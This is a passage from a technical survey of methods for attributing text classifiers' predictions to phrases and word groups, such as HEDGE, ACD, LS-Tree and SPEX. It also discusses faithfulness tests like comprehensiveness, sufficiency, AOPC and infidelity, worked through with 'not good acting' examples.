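- Q(S) applies the calculation in R′ to the whole group, adding up the shares of all its members.

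For "not" in "not good", the whole-group part of the Shapley value is −2.5 and the partial part is −1, so R is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. For "good", the parts are −2.5 and 2.5, so R is 0.5. R′ has the same values here because no effects cancel within either part. Q is 5/8.5, or 0.59, so by this measure a little over half of the two words' effect in this classifier involves both of them.

R can mislead when effects cancel. If a word had partial interactions of 4 with one neighbour and −4 with another, R would be the same as if neither interaction existed, while R′ and Q would include both.

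None of the measures is enough to find where a phrase begins and ends. The classifier in the earlier example adds 0.5 to the log-odds for "raining" and another 3.5 for the complete idiom "raining cats and dogs". The complete idiom has a Q of 3.5/4, or 0.875, because 0.5 of its total effect of 4 comes from "raining" alone. The fragment "cats and" has a Q of 1, because its words have no effect outside the idiom. Any other fragment without "raining" would also score higher than the complete idiom.

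### Tests on functions with known interactions

Nobody knows which interactions a language classifier has learned, so Zheng and colleagues first tested their measures on functions they had written themselves. Each function is a sum of terms, and each term has an effect only when a particular set of inputs is present. They trained small neural networks to reproduce 20 such functions and then measured three types of group. The table gives the average results.

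| Position of the group | R | R′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a term, and never split by one | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Inside one term but split by another | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Only ever split by terms | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

A network that had learned its function perfectly would give a Q of 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The results are close to that, so the measures can recover a simple structure from a trained network. This evidence is limited because the three types are based on the same rule as the measures, which is whether terms contain a group or split it. The functions also contain only AND terms, so we learn little from the experiment about how the measures behave when OR terms are needed.

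In another test, Zheng and colleagues calculated Shapley values and model outputs from their group scores and the partial interactions. The average errors were mostly near 10⁻⁷, which is what rounding would produce, and they confirm that the code works. The paper describes them as proof that the theory is correct, but the formulas only divide one sum into two parts and add them back, so they would be just as accurate for a classifier that gave random outputs.

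### Tests on film reviews

For text, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and a LLaMA model on SST-2. They chose ten words by hand in each sentence as players, giving 1,024 masked versions of each sentence. They marked some phrases as natural units and picked other groups of words at random for comparison.

One sentence praises the "mesmerizing performances" of a film's leads. This phrase had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. The other sentence calls a film one of the "scariest movies to come along in a long, long time, easily rivaling blair witch". The pair "rivaling blair" contains only part of the title of the film *The Blair Witch Project*, and it had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large. Single words in BERT-large showed the same pattern, with an R of 0.690 for "mesmerizing" and 0.677 for "performances", but 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair".

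"Rivaling blair" has a Q of 0.425, about what a pair with no special connection should have. This is much higher than the 0.013 average for split groups in the artificial functions because a language classifier has many small interactions, and some of them contain any given pair by chance. If every possible interaction among ten words had the same strength, every pair would have a Q of 0.445. "Mesmerizing performances" is well above that.

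The corresponding figure for a group of three words is only 0.20. Q therefore cannot be compared across phrases of different lengths unless the analyst corrects for length, and no single threshold can separate units from non-units.

The two examples support the idea that Q detects something real, but they were hand-picked. They also come from different sentences and differ in sentiment as well as in whether the words belong together, since "mesmerizing" is strong praise and neither "rivaling" nor "blair" is. Comparing "rivaling blair" with "blair witch" in the same sentence would be a better test, especially if repeated over hundreds of sentences with phrases chosen in advance.

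Agreement with human phrases is also weak evidence that a measure is accurate, because a classifier may not group words as people do. In Zheng and colleagues' study of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, five expert players found that some of the patterns of stones it had learned did not fit human intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these patterns may be new knowledge about the game.

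## How phrases are found

Every score so far needs a candidate phrase to start with. A 20-word review contains 210 unbroken runs of words and more than a million possible groups, far too many to show a reader. Candidates can come from the sentence's grammar, the classifier's behaviour or a person.

A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, picks out phrases without running the classifier. A search through the classifier's outputs can find combinations of words that aren't phrases in the linguistic sense. People recognise technical terms and idioms, but may also group words that the classifier doesn't treat as a unit.

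### Phrases from a parser

A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. If every phrase splits in two, the tree for 20 words has 39 nodes, counting the single words and the whole sentence. *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) runs the classifier once on the words of each node, then uses least squares to find the word scores whose sums come closest to those outputs.

Suppose the tree for "not good acting" joins "not" and "good" first. Its five nodes have values of −1 for "not", 2 for "good", 0 for "acting", −2 for "not good" and −4 for the whole text. The best-fitting scores are −2.375 for "not", 0.625 for "good" and −1.125 for "acting". These don't add up to −4 because they are fitted to all five values.

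Chen and Jordan prove that LS-Tree's scores would equal Banzhaf values if the tree contained every possible group. Merging two words into one player doesn't change the total of their Banzhaf values, though it can change the total of their Shapley values. In the example, "not" and "good" have Banzhaf values of −3.25 and 0.25, and the merged player has a value of −3. LS-Tree's scores lack this property because they use only a few of the groups.

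LS-Tree measures a phrase's interaction by adding the phrase's node to a regression that leaves out all larger phrases, and recording how much the word scores change. Without the node for "not good", the two words score −1 and 2. With it, they score −2 and 1, a total change of −2. For any two-word phrase, this measure is two-thirds of the Harsanyi dividend, which is −3 here.

The phrases and their scores depend on the parser. A different parser might join "good" and "acting" first, since "good acting" is also a phrase. "Not good" would then have no node and no score, and the score for "good" would rise from 0.625 to 1.625, even though the classifier is the same.

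For BERT on SST-2, phrases combining "not" with its neighbours had 1.7 times the average interaction score, and those with "but" had 2.1 times. However, "not" by itself scored 4.4 times the average. Chen and Jordan suggest that the models treat "not" as evidence in its own right because it is more common in one class than the other. In three reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate local businesses, the phrase around "while" scored 2.2 times the average when the word meant "whereas", but less than a tenth of the average when it referred to time. A model sensitive to the word's meaning would produce this difference, but three reviews are too few to establish that sensitivity.

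### Integrated Directional Gradients

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) also takes its phrases from a constituency tree, but scores them with gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for scoring single inputs. That method moves the numbers that represent the words in small steps from a neutral baseline to their actual values, and adds up the output's response to each number along the way.

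For a group S, the new method calculates the response in the direction of all the group's numbers at once. This simplifies to:

IDG(S) = (sum of the integrated gradients in S) / (length of the change in S)

The length is the distance between the group's baseline and its actual position. A group's "dividend" is the absolute value of IDG(S), scaled so that all the groups' dividends add up to 1. A phrase's final score is its own dividend plus those of all the tree's groups inside it.

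The formula for this dividend contains only the members' own scores, so it can't separate an interaction from a sum, and despite the name it isn't a Harsanyi dividend. If each word in "gripping, beautiful" adds 3 and the words don't interact, the pair's Harsanyi dividend is 0. If the two words are also equally far from the baseline, this formula gives the pair 6/√2, which is 1.41 times the 3 it gives each word. If "not" and "good" had integrated gradients of −3 and 3, it would give their pair 0, however strongly they interacted.

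The final score is never negative and never falls as a phrase grows. Sikdar and colleagues defend this by arguing that importance has no direction, and they show the sign separately. Because "not good" always scores at least as much as "good", readers have to rely on the sign to tell whether "not" weakens "good".

They give examples but no removal test, because they distrust the model's outputs on out-of-distribution texts. They consider their own method free of this problem, but the points it uses between the baseline and the real input don't correspond to any text either, so the objection seems to apply to their method too.

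### SyntaxShap

A dependency parser produces a different kind of tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses this tree to decide which coalitions of words to run through the model. A coalition can include words from one level of the tree only if it also includes every word from the levels above.

Suppose a parser attaches both "not" and "good" to "acting". The method then scores "not" at −3, the average of its effects in three contexts: the empty text (−1), "acting" (−1) and "good acting" (−7). "Good" scores 0.67 and "acting" scores 0, so the total is −2.33 rather than −4. The method never runs the model on "not good" without "acting", so it never measures what the phrase does by itself.

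SyntaxShap scores single words rather than phrases, and Amara and colleagues designed it to explain a model's choice of next word. To test it, they kept only the highest-scored half of the words in each prompt and added up how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words fell, so a lower total is better. The table shows the results on short sentences with and without negations.

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
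|---|---|---|
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.273 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.239 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.251 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.462 |
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.501 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, the larger and newer model. But random scores also beat the other three methods on that model, which casts doubt on the test or on how those methods were set up.

Amara and colleagues also examined 22 prompts in which Mistral's next word did not reflect a negation. SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations, but the scores may instead have been wrong. Deleting the negation from each prompt and checking whether the next word changes would help to decide between these two possibilities.

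They acknowledge that the method needs a correct tree, and recommend it only for English sentences without convoluted grammar. Film reviews and social media posts often don't fit that description.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs, works from the network's internal activations instead of altered texts. For any chosen phrase, it splits every number in the network's running memory into two parts. One part, β, comes from the phrase alone. The other, γ, comes from everything else, including the joint effects of the phrase and its context. The calculation follows the LSTM through the text:

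1. When the network multiplies two numbers, the method multiplies out their parts. A product of two β parts stays in β, and a product of β and γ goes to γ.
2. When the network applies a curved function such as tanh, the method averages the phrase's effect when it comes first and when it comes second: ½[tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]. This is a Shapley value for a game with two players.
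3. After the last word, the network's output layer converts β into the phrase's contribution to the logit.

Subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" gives their interaction. Murdoch and colleagues calculated this for short negated phrases in SST. The interactions clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting", while leave-one-out gave overlapping interactions for the two groups. Because the comparison is with human labels, this is good evidence that the scores are plausible, but weaker evidence that they match what the LSTM does. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the decomposition is only an approximation, because the contributions of different words combine nonlinearly.

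### Building phrases from single words

Contextual decomposition scores a given phrase but has no way to find phrases. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) adds a search for them and extends the scoring to convolutional networks. The method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores every word and selects the highest-scoring ones. It then tries adding one adjacent word to each selected group, ranks these extensions by how much they raise the score, and repeats until it has selected every word. In the paper's example, "very" and "good" form a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" turns it negative.

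The ranking doesn't measure interaction as the earlier sections define it. Extending "gripping" to "gripping, beautiful" raises the score by 3, but all of that increase comes from "beautiful" alone. ACD would therefore favour this phrase over one whose words have a joint effect of less than 3.

Singh and colleagues asked 11 graduate students to pick the more accurate of two models from their explanations. For film reviews, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition led to better choices than guessing, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The phrase scores may therefore have helped more than the search for phrases did. The students also ranked ACD highest for making them trust a model, although an inaccurate explanation could also increase trust.

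### Should a phrase's score depend on its context?

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that contextual decomposition doesn't isolate the phrase as intended. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The extra effect of combining two phrases is the score of the combination minus the scores of the two parts.
2. This subtraction is meaningful only if each part's score is independent of the other part.
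3. In contextual decomposition, β depends on γ wherever the network applies a curved function.
4. The same phrase can therefore have different scores in different sentences, and the subtraction mixes the interaction with effects of the context.

In the tanh formula, the phrase's share is 0.76 when β is 1 and γ is 0. If β stays at 1 but γ is 3, the share falls to 0.38, because the context has already pushed the function close to its maximum.

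Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, needs only the model's outputs. It has three steps:

1. A language model replaces the words around the phrase with other likely words, for example 20 times for the nearest ten words.
2. For each new context, the method records the output with the phrase and with padding tokens in its place.
3. The phrase's score is the average difference.

Suppose that replacing padding tokens with "not good" changes the log-odds by −4 before "acting", −3 before "plot" and −2 before "value". If the language model proposes these three words equally often, "not good" scores the average, −3. The one-player score from earlier is also −3, but only by coincidence, because it averages over texts with and without "acting" rather than texts in which another word replaces it.

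Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores for BERT on SST-2 with human sentiment labels for the same phrases. The correlation was 0.66 for sampling and occlusion, 0.49 for running the model on the phrase alone, 0.41 for removing the phrase from the full text and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. This is another test of plausibility, and it favours a score that averages over contexts because each label describes a phrase rather than its role in one review.

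Context independence is a reasonable requirement for learning how a classifier generally treats a phrase, but it is less suitable for explaining a single prediction. In "not good acting", most replacements for "not" would probably leave "good" as praise, so "good" would get a positive score. But in the actual text, "good" lowers the log-odds from −1 to −4. Jin and colleagues accept that their scores describe the model's average behaviour, which they call a global explanation.

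The method also needs phrases to score. For SST-2 they came from the dataset's parse trees, and for another task from ACD's search.

### HEDGE

Chen and colleagues presented HEDGE in 2020, in the paper with the "waste of good performance" example. It works from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every current span and every place to cut it, calculate the Shapley interaction index between the two pieces. The players are spans, not words, and only the two pieces and their neighbours take part. Everything else is missing.
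3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score each new piece, and repeat until only single words remain.

The score is the probability of the predicted class minus the highest probability of any other class, when the classifier reads only that span.

The model predicts "negative" for "not good acting" with a probability of 0.98. Cutting after "not" gives an interaction between "not" and "good acting" of 0.98 − 0.73 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.70. Cutting after "good" gives an interaction between "not good" and "acting" of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.10. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is weaker, so it splits off "acting" first and keeps "not good" together. The scores are 0.76 for "not good", 0 for "acting", 0.46 for "not" and −0.76 for "good".

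HEDGE uses the interaction to choose where to cut, but not to compute the score. A span's score is a version of the phrase-alone score, so it doesn't measure the phrase's effect when the rest of the review is present. In the earlier "not bad" example, the interaction was 4 but the phrase alone left the log-odds at 0. That interaction would favour keeping the two words together, but HEDGE would then give them a score of 0.

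The score also doesn't subtract the output for the empty text. If a classifier gives a fully padded text an 80% chance of being negative, a word with no effect scores 0.6 in a negative review.

Redundant words are a further problem because the formula selects the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. In a positive review, "superb, excellent" has a negative interaction because either word alone is enough for a positive prediction. HEDGE would therefore tend to split the pair early, even though the classifier's responses to the two words are closely linked.

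Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans from the bottom up, but this worked less well. In "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version didn't connect "waste" with "good" until the last merge. They attribute the weaker results to errors in the interaction scores. These errors are larger when there are many small spans, and they accumulate as the spans merge.

### The 2020 results and a later retest

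Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE by deleting the top-scored 20% of words from each review and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability (AOPC). Ju, Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar test in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022). The table gives both sets of results for BERT on SST-2; higher values are better.

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
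|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.420 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.462 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.497 |
| Ju and colleagues' method | not tested | 0.537 |

HEDGE's lead in the 2020 test was small, and leave-one-out did better when the test deleted fewer words. More importantly, the test ranked single words from the bottom of the hierarchy. Each word's score is the classifier's output on that word alone, so it would be the same wherever HEDGE cut the text. The test therefore did not measure whether HEDGE finds the right phrases or scores them well.

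Ju and colleagues included groups in their test. They gave each word an equal share of its group's score, selected whole groups where possible and deleted the same number of words for every method. In this test, HEDGE did worse than LIME, which scores only single words. LIME's score of 0.134 in the earlier test was probably due to a fault in the set-up, since LIME did not score so far below leave-one-out again. The two tests used separately fine-tuned models, so the small differences between their results mean little.

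### Groups of separated words

HEDGE and ACD both require the words in a group to be adjacent. Ju and colleagues argue that this rule suits human readers but not models like BERT, in which every word can interact directly with every other. Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. It measures interaction by removing each group in turn and recording the absolute change in the other group's score, so redundant words count as strongly linked.

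They also ran a version of their method that could merge only adjacent groups. It did worse than the full method on both datasets at every share of words removed. This is better evidence against the adjacency rule than the comparison with HEDGE, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But random merging also slightly improved on single-word scores at some settings for the short reviews in SST-2, so some of the method's advantage there may come from having more groups to choose from.

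Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, give the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "Even" and "sorrow" belong together. To find such pairs quickly, they train two small add-on models to read grammar and sentiment from BERT's internal representations. They combine the outputs with a leave-one-out score for each word and link the words into a tree, so the groups reflect both the grammar and the classifier.

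They describe the leave-one-out score as a simple way to estimate the Shapley value, assuming that larger contexts already include the effects of smaller ones. The running example contradicts this, since "not" has a leave-one-out score of −7 and a Shapley value of −3.5. Their method removed more of the predicted probability than Ju and colleagues' method did, with a difference of 0.235 on one set of film reviews. But that test again ranked single words, so it is weak evidence about groups of words.

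### "Not … at all" and idioms

Suppose a classifier's response to "not funny at all" includes an interaction between "not" and "funny", and another between "not" and "at all" that makes the criticism stronger. A constituency tree has no node that contains "not" and "at all" without "funny", and HEDGE and ACD cannot form such a group either. In HEDGE's sample review, "Not a bad movie at all!", the candidate explanations are "bad movie" and "not a bad", neither of which includes "at all". These methods can score the whole of "not funny at all", but that score also includes everything "funny" contributes.

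Ju and colleagues' method and SPEX can both group the separated words. A person can too, if the software accepts groups with gaps.

Fixed idioms are easier for most methods. "Raining cats and dogs" is a phrase in a normal parse tree, so LS-Tree can score it as a unit. In the earlier example, "raining" alone added 0.5 to the log-odds and the whole idiom added 4. In the text "It was raining cats and dogs", a cut before "raining" splits no interaction, while any cut inside the idiom splits an interaction of 3.5. HEDGE would therefore split off "It was" first and keep the idiom whole.

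Building the same idiom from single words is harder. Extending "raining" to "raining cats" or "raining cats and" doesn't raise the score, which rises only when the fourth word is added. ACD ranks extensions by their immediate gain, so it would tend to extend other phrases first. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring interactions with the rest of the text present. Any two of the idiom's words then have an interaction of 3.5, because removing either one breaks the idiom.

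These are predictions for an invented classifier, and the evidence from real ones consists of single examples. Jin and colleagues found that BERT treated "a breath of fresh air" as positive inside a negative review, and Sikdar and colleagues show a restaurant review in which "not all that" makes the overall sentiment negative. Idioms with a gap, such as "takes its audience for granted", should cause the same problem as "not … at all".

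### Choosing groups since 2025

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, are the most general methods for finding groups from the model's behaviour, since they don't need a parser and can group words that aren't adjacent. Butler and colleagues describe their aim as finding which combinations of inputs matter, before other methods investigate how the model computes with them. They return overlapping sets of words, but one-player scores and Owen values need groups that don't overlap, so an analyst still has to decide whether "not" belongs with "funny" or with "at all".

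Other recent work lets people choose the groups, through a glossary of terms in C-SHAP and by selecting them directly in CafGa. Boyle and colleagues warn that using only a few groups can hide important details, but they don't settle how to advise users on the right number.

For long prompts, the groups can follow the document's layout. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores whole retrieved passages or blocks of instructions. It argues that a group should score at least as high as any single member if the other members add nothing once the model has that member and everything outside the group. That condition is plausible for passages that repeat each other. It fails for "not good", because a classifier that has read "good acting" still lacks "not", which reverses the prediction.

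When groups come from a person, a parser or a document's layout, an analyst can check them against the model by measuring the interactions between words in different groups. If a parser or user split "not" from "at all" in "not funny at all", a strong interaction between them would be evidence against that split.

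## Testing a score by removing or keeping words

An analyst can check a phrase's score by altering the text again. If the phrase matters to the prediction, removing it should weaken the prediction, and keeping only the phrase should preserve most of the prediction's strength. These tests need only the classifier, and researchers use them more than any others as evidence of faithfulness. The results are easy to misread because the tests use the same classifier outputs as the scores.

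### What faithfulness requires of a phrase score

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They advise against testing this with human judgement, since anyone who could recognise the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users aren't evidence of faithfulness either. Suppose an explanation tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

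Nobody can read a network's reasoning from its parameters and compare it with a score, so researchers test the network's behaviour instead. Jacovi and Goldberg find that tests based on removing words rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They call this the linearity assumption but don't endorse it. The phrase "not good" violates it because the effect of "good" depends on "not". Treating the phrase as a unit solves the problem only if the phrase doesn't interact with the rest of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies the model, and they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful.

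A phrase score can also be accurate about one thing and inaccurate about another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a score can only be accurate about a specific claim, and that the same score can stand for several claims. For example, the score of −4 for "not good" is exactly right about the effect of removing the phrase from the full text, but wrong about the phrase's effect on its own.

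*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. In the running example, the one-player scores are −3 for "not good" and −1 for "acting", but removing them has effects of −4 and −2. Each score is off by 1, so the scores meet the first condition with a tolerance of 1 but not 0.5. The second condition concerns out-of-distribution inputs, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet it.

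### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let R be the words that an explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R only)

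High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the selected words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Both measures use the same class, even if the model would label the altered text differently.

For "not good acting", the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.982. The table gives both measures for four possible selections.

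| Words selected | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.935 | 0.251 |
| not good | 0.482 | 0.101 |
| not acting | 0.863 | 0.251 |
| good acting | 0.251 | 0.935 |

"Not good" has the best sufficiency, but "not acting" beats it on comprehensiveness, because removing "not" and "acting" leaves the compliment "good".

Redundant words make sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in a different way. In "dull, boring, tedious", where any one word is enough for the full effect, selecting "dull" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations given in different languages, takes this combination to mean that the selected words could justify the prediction on their own but weren't necessary for it.

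### AOPC and the deletion and insertion curves

Both measures depend on how many words the explanation selects. An analyst can reduce this dependence by ranking all the words, removing them one after another and averaging the falls. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [ p(x) − p(x without the top k words) ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = L, the largest number of words removed. The deletion curve plots p(x without the top k words) against k, and the insertion curve plots p(top k words only). A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. The average gap between p(x) and the insertion curve is the matching version of sufficiency.

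The next table compares two rankings for "not good acting". The first goes from the most to the least negative Shapley value, and the second keeps the phrase together.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | AOPC | Insertion curve | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, acting, good | 0.98, 0.05, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.570 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.73, 0.98 | 0.246 |
| not, good, acting | 0.98, 0.05, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 | 0.209 |

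The Shapley ranking has the better AOPC but the worse sufficiency, so which ranking counts as more faithful depends on the measure chosen.

Published AOPC figures aren't always calculated the same way. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, while the HEDGE figures in the previous section use only the top 20%. Chen and colleagues also report a second measure, which replaces words with padding tokens instead of deleting them. They call it log-odds, but it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The choice of measure affects how the methods rank. For BERT on SST-2, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values were almost level on AOPC, but Shapley values did clearly better on the second measure (−0.836 against −0.723, where lower is better).

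### Phrases of different lengths

The formulas also work for phrases. R can be one phrase, and a deletion curve can remove whole phrases in order of their scores. But removing a longer phrase usually lowers the probability more because it leaves less text. Suppose that removing a two-word phrase from a review lowers the probability by 0.30 and removing an eight-word phrase lowers it by 0.45. If removing random two-word phrases lowers it by 0.05 on average and removing random eight-word phrases lowers it by 0.40, the shorter phrase has the larger effect for its length, 0.25 above average compared with 0.05.

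Removing more words does not always lower the probability more. In the running example, removing "not" lowers it by 0.935, but removing "not good" lowers it by only 0.482, because that also removes the misleading praise. Dividing the fall by the number of words would be a poor correction, since it assumes that every extra word adds to the effect.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, using BERT and BART models fine-tuned on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Each type of explanation gets the same number of tokens. If the top-scored spans contain seven tokens, for example, they are compared with the seven top-scored single tokens. Sun and colleagues then count how often the predicted label changes when they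 remove those tokens or keep only those tokens.

The twelve comparisons covered two datasets, two models and three ways of computing the scores. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in the other five, so spans never came first. Spans had the best sufficiency in seven of the twelve. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in a span, which often contribute little to the prediction but make the remaining text more coherent.

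Their random baseline doesn't show whether the spans were the right ones. It matched the number of tokens but picked them separately, and a classifier may handle an unbroken run of words better than scattered ones, whatever the words are. A fairer baseline for a phrase is a random run of the same length from the same text. A 20-word review has only 19 runs of two words, so an analyst can test all of them. Even if the chosen phrase ranks first, a run picked at random would have a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, of doing the same. A single review this short therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level, so the analyst has to combine results from many reviews.

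### HEDGE's cohesion score

Removing a phrase tests whether it matters, but not whether its words belong together. Chen and colleagues designed the cohesion score for the second purpose. They take the phrase out of the text and put its words back one at a time in random positions. They repeat this 100 times per text and average the fall in the predicted class's probability:

cohesion score = average of [ p(x) − p(x with the phrase's words scattered) ]

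The table gives the results for the top-scored phrase in each review.

| Method and model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that HEDGE is good at finding important phrases and that BERT uses context more than the older networks do. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. HEDGE leads ACD by only 0.005 and 0.012, and the test has no random phrases for comparison. Phrase length may also affect the scores, since scattering more words does more damage. Both methods can select very long phrases. Chen and colleagues limited them to five words in a study with human annotators, but they mention no such limit for the cohesion score. The second conclusion is plausible, although BERT might react just as strongly to the scattering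 of any words.

More fundamentally, the cohesion score measures sensitivity to word order, which none of the scores in the earlier sections describe. The scattered text contains the same words as the original, so the table of values for "not good acting" has only one entry for every ordering of those words. Suppose a classifier reverses its response to "good" whenever "not" appears anywhere in the text. "Not good" would still have an interaction of −3, but its cohesion score would be zero. A phrase whose words don't interact in the game-theoretic sense could also get a high cohesion score if scattering them breaks up another phrase nearby.

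### Scores that pass by definition

In the running example, the removal score for "not good" is −4. An analyst who tests this score by removing the phrase and measuring the change in log-odds will get −4 again. The test would match the score for any classifier, because it repeats the calculation that produced the score.

The keep-only test is related in the same way to the phrase-alone score, which is −2. It measures the gap between the outputs for the full text and the phrase alone, −4 − (−2) = −2, which equals the score only by coincidence. The outputs for the full text and the empty text don't depend on the phrase, so the phrase with the strongest phrase-alone score in the direction of the prediction always leaves the smallest gap.

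The next table shows how far each of the four phrase scores is from the phrase's effect in the full text (−4) and from its effect alone (−2).

| Score for "not good" | Value | Error for removal | Error for phrase alone | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Phrase alone | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One player | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed | −3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The one-player score has the lowest mean squared error, but this too is true by definition, because the score is the average of the two effects and the average of two numbers minimises the squared error.

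Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that leave-one-out is the best possible method on two single-word tests. One removes the top-scored word and checks whether the prediction flips, and the other correlates each word's score with the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues had suspected something similar when leave-one-out beat HEDGE with only a few words deleted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a related example in which some researchers check whether the scores add up to the change in output, which Shapley values do automatically.

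*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that tests that remove or keep words measure how similar an explanation method is to the test rather than how faithful it is. Some evidence suggests that this affects published comparisons. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compared comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a test of whether a multilingual model's explanations agree across translations of the same text. Methods that alter the input looked more faithful on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than on the translation test, which the paper attributes to noise from out-of-distribution texts. The translation test has its own weakness, since a model may process two languages differently, and faithful explanations would then differ too.

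Zhou and Shah draw the opposite conclusion from circularity. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, researchers should search for the ranking that scores best on them. Their search builds a ranking from the most important word down, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The table gives average results for a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews.

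| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the model, and its rankings also did well on average on several related measures. Their proposal is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which deletions weaken a prediction, but it doesn't show that deletion is the right test. They acknowledge that anyone can invent a measure that ranks a favoured method first, such as closeness to that method's own scores.

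### Predicting many unseen texts

A common reply to the circularity objection is that a good explanation should predict the classifier's outputs for many altered texts, including texts not used to calculate the scores. A score that only repeats one measurement should fail to predict the other outputs.

Explanation infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Chih-Kuan Yeh and others, is a test of this kind. For words, it comes to:

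infidelity = average of [ (sum of the scores of the removed words) − (actual change in output) ]²

The average covers many sets of removed words, and a lower value is better. A related test, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of a fixed size and measures the correlation between the two quantities. Correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all twice as large as they should be can still get a perfect result.

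For "not good acting", the leave-one-out scores are −7, −3 and −2, and the Shapley values are −3.5, 0 and −0.5. The table gives their infidelity in log-odds.

| Sets of words removed | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Every single word | 0 | 7.8 |
| Every pair of words | 16.3 | 3.5 |

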